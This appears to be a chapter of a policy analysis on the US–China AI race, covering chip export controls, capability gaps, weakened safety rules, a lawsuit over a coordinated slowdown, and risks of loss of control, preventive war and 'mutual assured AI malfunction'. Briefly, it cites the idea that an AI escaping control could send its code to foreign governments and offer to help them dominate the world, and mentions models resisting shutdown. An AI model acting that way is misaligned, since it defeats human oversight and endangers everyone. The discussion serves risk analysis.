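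Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. These advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes a meeting in Tokyo where an expert from a leading Chinese university gave a similar account. He said there was some Chinese interest in AGI, but it did not drive Communist Party policy or most investment.

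The same expert also said that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said so publicly. There have also been signs of more ambitious talk since late 2025. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". They treat it as an exception to the general picture, and the official plans support that view. But those plans are public, and a government that wanted to hide such an ambition would be careful not to reveal it in them.

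### Spending, secrecy and travel

American companies are spending on a scale that suggests a race. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026 (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). The Chinese AGI developers have much less money. Zhipu AI raised a total of about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

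Figures for private investment leave out the Chinese state's ample funds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists, among other signs of rivalry, the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). But the state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious government effort to build AGI.

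That test may be too strict. The American push for AGI is also spread among competing companies, and people don't conclude from this that the United States isn't trying to build it. A better reason to doubt that China is racing is that its companies publish so much. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release their models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up a trained model and run it. Countries in the nuclear arms race kept their bomb designs secret, and Rendall and colleagues note that neither that secrecy nor the technology controls of the time have appeared in AI so far. The leading American developers are more secretive and don't release the weights of their best models, but they have commercial reasons for that.

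*The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, a step that recalls the Cold War. A government might do this to protect secrets it thinks will decide a race, or because it fears that the Americans will detain or recruit its experts. Both countries distrust each other, and the warning is stronger evidence of that than of a race to AGI.

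### Selling chips to a rival

Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else, so a United States bent on reaching AGI first would probably keep its best chips away from them. For a while it mostly tried to. The Biden administration repeatedly tightened export controls on chips after 2022, and in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. A few months later it let sales resume, which annoyed Washington's national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts.

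Then, after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said that he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a more powerful processor that can train advanced models. The details are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. From January it considered each application on its merits, if the exporter could show that:

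- the sale would not delay any American customer's order;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before they left;
- the buyer would keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- shipments of the product to China would be no more than half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

If sales reached the limit, China would get one of every three H200s that went to the two countries. The US government would also collect a 25% tariff, because the chips are made in Taiwan and had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Three people told The Information that the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

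None of this fits an all-out race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that gives away part of its lead has less room to be careful and is more likely to lose. Rendall and colleagues therefore treat the H200 sales as evidence that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

Defenders of the sales say that refusing them would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to build its own. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earns money from every sale, but the argument is coherent. If AI improves gradually and countries are competing for market share, a country can sell its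 second-best chips, keep the best ones at home and still come out ahead. The argument is very weak if the first AGI decides the competition, because market share in ten years' time will not matter.

Beijing's response is harder to reconcile with a race. It has limited imports of the H200. American licences are thought to let each approved company buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. A government that thought AGI was close, and that the first to build it would dominate the world, would hardly leave those chips in storage. Beijing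 wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and seems willing to slow its own AI companies to do it, which makes sense if it is preparing for decades of rivalry rather than a contest that ends in two or three years.

The United States tightened its policy again on 16 November 2026, with a Commerce Department rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in Malaysia instead. Data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes must now identify their end users. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. The rule's stated purpose is to hinder the training of "advanced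 SI models" (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). SI is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

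These two events make the United States look more like a country in a race than it did in the summer, but they followed a scandal. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump's own comments on the affair are also evidence against an all-out race, in which the United States would not hold back to protect a trade truce. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said that he understood both sides, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

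### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single score. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match an American model's score, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's own estimate is close to Epoch's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. According to Digital Today, the figure comes from nine tests in five areas, on which the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier in August 2025. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, which could bias its estimate, but Epoch is independent and reached a similar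 one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, an earlier Chinese model. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 200-point gain multiplies them by a little over three. If Kimi K2.5 could solve half of a set of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about three-quarters. Chinese models are improving fast, but American models are too, and the lag has persisted.

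The gap looked smaller in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and the blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, and developers tend to choose tests that suit them. But the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also ranked Kimi K3 third in its index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI published a preliminary comparison as well, but its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on a single test with 41 tasks.

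The 2026 AI Index gives the smallest figure, a 2.7% gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models. When the top models all score about the same, a small percentage difference can represent many months of work, so the estimates in months are more useful here.

These comparisons all stop in the summer of 2026 and cover only models that outsiders can test. An American laboratory with a much better unreleased model would have a longer lead than the comparisons show.

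Compute is harder to compare because no public register records who owns which chips. The indirect evidence all suggests that the United States has more. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, China cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, and several of China's largest internet companies secured only about 10,000 H200s each after a year of negotiation. Domestic chips make up some of the difference, but Chinese developers still report a shortage.

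China could lag the United States by seven or eight months whether or not it was racing. A company that only wanted to sell a cheap and competent product would follow the leaders at about that distance, by copying their published methods and training on their models' output. The lag matters more for the claim that the United States has no time to be careful. Other things being equal, an American developer that spent three extra months on safety tests would still be ahead, though one that stopped for a year probably would not.

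### Is the race an American invention?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than most critics of the race framing. In his chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He returned to the subject in April 2026 in *When the chips are down*, written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly among American companies.

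This section has already described most of his evidence about China: the official plans, the sceptical advisers and the absence of a Manhattan Project. The rest concerns who says the US is racing China and what they ask for when they say it. OpenAI's submission to the government on the 2025 plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar appeals in the submissions from Anthropic and Google. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War".

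People who favour racing can accept nearly all of this and still reasonably reply that China is short of chips, not ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. Spreading AI through industry suits what China does have, such as factories and specialised data. Its modest aims may therefore result from its circumstances and might change with them. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI. If it did, it would find several companies that already want to build AGI and are only months behind the leaders. American planners therefore have to consider what China could do by 2028, in addition to its stated aims in 2026.

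This reply is a good reason not to be complacent, but it doesn't show that China is racing now. It also supports export controls more than it supports faster AI development. If a chip shortage is holding China back, the United States has some time while the shortage lasts.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. He and Loke accept that the two countries will be rivals in AI for now. The story he calls a fiction is that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence in order to rule the world, and the public evidence mostly supports him. "Almost entirely" may be a little strong, because the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Chinese executives talk about AGI without any prompting from Washington.

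### How a false belief could start a race

Even if the United States and China are not racing, their leaders can start a race that neither side wants by acting as if there already were one. Consider Case B from the last section, in which each country prefers to be careful, but only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will be careful too. Suppose that Washington wants market share and has no plan to rush to AGI, but Chinese officials see the export controls and read an American plan that opens with a race for global dominance. If their confidence that the United States will be careful falls below 86%, their best choice is to hurry. American officials then see China hurrying, take this as proof that they were right about the race, and hurry as well.

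There is some evidence that the first part of this is happening. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the 2025 plan came out. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Export controls may have a similar effect on industry. Kulacki notes that some analysts think American restrictions have sped up China's technological progress by forcing the country to become self-reliant.

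However, Americans have been talking about this race since 2017, and the talk has not yet made AGI the main aim of China's official plans, which are still mostly about factories, services and economic growth. If Beijing changed its mind, it would probably change how it treats chips before it changed its plans, because any serious attempt to reach AGI first would need all the compute China could get. In November 2026 the H200 chips were still in Hong Kong, so there was no sign of such a change.

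## Whether the rivalry has weakened safeguards

Countries can compete hard without lowering their standards. When a safety rule fails after a politician warns about China, the cause may instead be companies lobbying to protect their profits or politicians who dislike regulation whatever China does. Better evidence would be a case in which officials were about to adopt a safeguard, said they feared losing to the rival, and then dropped or weakened it. Something close to this happened in Washington in May 2026.

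### The order Trump called off

Joe Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and called such safeguards a threat to "American technological leadership". In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking skills, and the administration began to reconsider. Officials drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before letting anyone else use them.

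Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (AP, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that weakened the rule by cutting the 90 days to 30.

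But China was not the only influence on Trump. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced AI. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reported that industry advocates also feared the order would hurt profits if it slowed the release of new models. They would have had that worry even if China had no AI industry.

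The safeguard did not lose much, either, since both versions were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), a collection of expert reactions, Nitansha Bansal called the signed order "a landmark shift toward caution". That is fair if the order is compared with the previous 16 months. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with Biden's policy instead, and notes that a mandatory requirement had come back as a voluntary one.

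Within months of cancelling a voluntary order for fear of China, the Trump administration went further than that order and held back American models, although China had promised nothing in return. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes what amounts to a secret licensing system. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The White House finished a framework for testing models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

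### Congress and the states

Lobbyists were citing competition with China to argue against AI regulation in Congress before Trump returned to office. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a 2024 report that the technology industry seemed to have reversed a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give away America's edge. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. One of them feared that if the rules were too aggressive, "we'll wind up ceding ground to China". In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

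Congress had few AI rules to weaken, so the fight moved to state laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that same month, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but the ban did not become law. In November Trump urged Republicans to put a federal AI standard into the annual defence bill (Reason, *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order*, 2025). In December he signed an executive order that describes a "race with adversaries", sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold money from states that have them. In a student newspaper column, *Trump's AI executive order is about 'wokeness,' not national security* (2026), Barry argues that the administration's chip exports undercut this rationale. The H200 sales do make it hard to believe that fear of China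 was the only motive.

US states have kept legislating on AI. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophe or China.

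Federal proposals have also become stricter. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft included audits of the leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft still did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September senators were negotiating a bill that would still override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

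By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision of the June draft, is the loosest and has no binding federal safety standards.

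These are still only bills. SAFE is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. Still, a race to the bottom should have pushed Congress toward weaker safeguards, but in 18 months the debate moved from whether states could regulate AI at all to how the federal government should do it.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

The clearest examples of US officials citing China as a reason not to slow AI development came in September 2026. Asked about a pause on the 8th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On the 12th, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by saying that the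 United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but also worried about the country losing its edge.

Bessent's answer is the race-to-the-bottom argument, since it makes American restraint depend entirely on Chinese restraint. Trump gave other reasons as well, blaming unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen" and suggesting that winning would itself help with the risks. His allies called the safety concerns overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A Chinese offer to slow down would address Bessent's objection, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

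Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). But the administration has done more than the president's words suggest. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One requires the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

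### China's rules

China's reasons for weakening a rule are harder to find out, because its officials do not debate in public. The best-known case is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which produces text and images. The draft would have required every service to get a licence in advance and providers to guarantee that the output was true. The final version dropped both requirements, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts, though it kept the security assessments and the rule that models must respect "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing's leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

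According to Baker and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments have each retreated from their more ambitious proposals to avoid falling behind the other. Their evidence from China includes an argument made there that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. That argument need not be about the United States, since a government worried about its economy and an ageing population could fear slow growth more than a foreign rival. Beijing also had a good reason, apart from the rivalry, to drop the guarantee that everything a language model produces is true, because it would have been impossible to keep.

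The remaining rules were still stricter than anything in American federal law. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding Chinese national regulations on AI. Before releasing a generative model to the public, a Chinese company must register it and test it with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct". The company must also screen its training data. The final rules had dropped the general licensing requirement, but some companies still waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. China has since added rules on psychological harm to users, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content.

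China imposed these burdens while it was well behind, when a simple race to the bottom should have produced the fewest rules. But the rules mostly protect the Communist Party's control of information. A model can give approved answers about subversion and still help someone design a pathogen, or resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. China's record shows that a government in a technological contest will accept the burden of safeguards it cares about, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would do the same for safeguards against losing control of AI.

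### Does giving up regulation buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that national security matters most. But he thinks giving up the rules could improve security only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules would have slowed developers down a lot, and the country was safer without them.

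Abiri doubts that the lead would last, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Measured in time, the gap has been steadier, at about seven or eight months, but even that is too little to justify a permanent loss of protection. A few months might be enough, however, if the first AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because the lead would have to last only until then. This part of Abiri's case therefore depends on doubting that AGI would give such an advantage (see "Second outcome without a treaty: one side leads and sets the terms").

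Abiri's discussion of the cost of regulation relies partly on research about environmental rules. A review of that research found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. The comparison with AI is limited, because a safety rule might stop an AI company from releasing its best product, while a carmaker that meets an emissions standard still has a car to sell.

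His argument about security is the strongest of the three. He expects deregulation to expose a country to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers could build AGI that they cannot control. Much of this danger comes from a country's own companies. A terrorist could use an American model against Americans no matter which country led the race, so the United States has a selfish reason to test its models even if China tests nothing. Mythos probably changed policy in Washington when years of warnings had not because a model that can break into American banks and hospitals is a security problem at home.

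Sheehan's own account of China gives some support to the view that rules slow the leader, since testing there delayed some releases by months. Delays that long would use up much of the American lead. The American restrictions also applied more to American developers than to their Chinese competitors, because the secret framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation. A Fox News opinion piece complains that a maze of state rules threatens American innovation while Beijing "has one plan — and it's executing it". Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022.

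Sheehan replies that money, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation. He writes that Chinese companies largely caught up after the 2023 rules took effect, and that American companies have since regained some ground because they have more capital and chips. He doesn't credit the rules with China's progress. His evidence shows that a country can regulate heavily and still advance quickly, but not how much faster China would have advanced without the rules. Because China tested mainly for political content, its experience is also weak evidence of how much ground a country would lose by holding back a model because it is dangerous.

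How much a rule would reduce the American lead over China, which is about eight months, depends on the kind of rule. A 90-day review would delay a release by at most three months and a 30-day review by at most one, so Trump saved American companies no more than two months per release by shortening the review. He saved them even less time in the race to AGI, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. A limit on training, however, would reduce the lead by the full length of the delay. Competition with China is a reasonable argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor argument against a month of testing.

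### What developers do

Neither country's rules describe everything its developers do, and the two countries have strict safeguards in different places:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Voluntary on paper, though the government has held back some models | Compulsory for generative models offered to the public |
| Main subject of the tests | Hacking and other threats to national security | Political and social content |
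| Checks by outsiders | Government testers now; private auditors due by the end of 2026 | Regulators review the companies' results |
| Research on frontier safety | Well established | Newer |

American developers have done more work on the dangers that a treaty would address, but much of it rests on promises they can change. Baker and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, leading companies had in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, published safety frameworks that lacked commitments, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed products to market. Rivalry with China can explain very little of this. When companies were rushing out their first chatbots in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind, so the companies almost certainly feared other American companies.

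A more recent retreat fits the theory of a race almost exactly. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. According to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), the company would no longer promise to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team likewise takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. The competitor could be Chinese, but Anthropic's closest rivals were OpenAI and Google.

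### Competition at home, and the law

The companies say much the same about themselves. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior AI researchers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Investors add to that pressure, because a company that has raised billions of dollars needs products to sell. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model to compete and satisfy investors.

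The natural solution would be for the companies to slow down together. When Amodei suggested this, Sacks told the AI leaders that they could do it without the government by agreeing not to build superintelligence, ABC13 Houston reports. Within a week, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly making such an agreement.

The plaintiffs sued in a federal court in California on 18 September and want to represent other paying subscribers. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that the plan began to take shape with the July statement. They say that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less,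 so an agreement among competitors to slow down breaks antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict competition.

The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if society left safety to private agreements between powerful companies.

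The suit may fail, since the companies will presumably argue that four executives did not make a contract by publicly supporting an idea. Even so, it is an obstacle, because a company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to talk to them first, and the suit makes that conversation risky. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. China has no part in this dispute, and Congress could settle it with a safety law binding every American developer, which companies could obey without any agreement among themselves.

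### How much China explains

Competition with China probably explains little of the weakening in companies' own safety practices. Without a Chinese AI industry, American companies would still have rushed out their chatbots in 2023, and Anthropic would still have had OpenAI and Google close behind it. The industry would also still have lobbied against the May 2026 order and state laws, with the agreement of politicians who oppose regulation on principle.

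The rivalry explains more of what the federal government has failed to do. Without competition from China, opponents of regulation would have lacked their most persuasive argument, which appeals to Democrats as well as Republicans. Trump might have signed the first version of his order, and Congress might have passed a safety law by now. The rivalry is still only one of several causes of this inaction, and it seems to have delayed and weakened new safeguards more often than it has removed existing ones. In China, its influence is harder to separate from the government's desire for economic growth.

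Most American cases so far have involved voluntary schemes or bills that never became law, so there have been few strong safeguards for the rivalry to weaken. The December bills would create a stronger one by letting the government keep an American company's best model off the market. If Congress weakens those bills, and members who acknowledge the danger cite China as the reason, the evidence of a race to the bottom will be much stronger.

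## First outcome without a treaty: disaster

If the US and Chinese governments agree on nothing, the AI race may end in disaster. A disaster might also finally frighten them into an agreement, but only if the first one is small enough for people to recover from.

Rendall and colleagues think that losing control of AI could be far worse than losing the race or even going to war, because it could endanger humanity's survival. (For what happens if one side simply wins, see "Second outcome without a treaty: one side leads and sets the terms".)

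### How racing makes loss of control more likely

Alignment research has to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence, since people may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards. A race leaves less time for that research, draws people and money away from safety research, and gives developers a reason to loosen the restraints on their systems.

Racing also makes joint research harder, although neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. If they worked on alignment together, whichever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. But they have other disputes, and before the AI talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged officials to discuss loss of control and not spend all their time on distillation and export controls. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which Washington accuses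 Chinese companies of doing with American models.

A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for outsiders to find mistakes in safety work. Secrecy is still limited in China, where the leading companies continue to publish their models' weights.

Rivalry could help an AI system trying to escape control. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system might send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would be the most likely to accept.

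The danger grows with the number of countries that take the risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a race between several powers to Russian roulette. If two countries each ran an independent 10% risk of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 19%. With five countries, it would be 41%. These figures would be lower if the countries used similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

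Some people think the danger is a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since in it a competitor with a comfortable lead takes more care. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. If alignment took an extra two years, a lead of about eight months would be too short.

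### How likely is it?

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many of these researchers probably had no settled estimate.

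Rendall and colleagues use another result from the same survey, that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But an AI system that seeks power might not get it. The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

Some people who work on the problem are more worried. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He knows the technology well, but people who think the danger is serious are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

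Forecasters with good records on other subjects gave much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which they debated the risks with specialists for months. At the end, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. But the forecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They could still have been right about the danger, though the slower progress they expected would have made it smaller.

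Sceptics also have arguments that don't depend on forecasts. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is supposed to be something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet turned out to be dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. On this view, AI will cause a series of serious accidents, but people will have time to respond to each.

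Fearon's point is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, including estimates close to zero. The argument for restraint doesn't depend on a high estimate, either. In the forum post's model of the race, a 5% risk is enough if disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good, and most people would probably say that extinction is much worse than that. Leaders may take the risk anyway (see "Why a rival can make each side less careful").

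### War over a rival's lead

A war could start before anyone had built a superintelligence, if one government became convinced that the other was about to build one. Countries that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. A sudden lead in AI might look like such an advantage, particularly if it removed the threat of nuclear retaliation by letting one country find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down its missiles.

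Experts disagree about whether AI could do this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. But a government that wrongly believed its forces were vulnerable could still be quick to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

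They think preventive war is unlikely at present, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over software that seems harmless. A visible intelligence explosion could change that. In 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A RAND working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), also finds that the probability of war is low. It considers three scenarios and concludes that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a country with a monopoly would be stronger than its opponent, while a country that was behind would be weaker. If the paper is right, the danger of war would continue after one country won the race, and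 the winner might well be the attacker.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country that makes a bid for superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If both countries expect this, neither has much reason to make such a bid, and they can develop AI more slowly.

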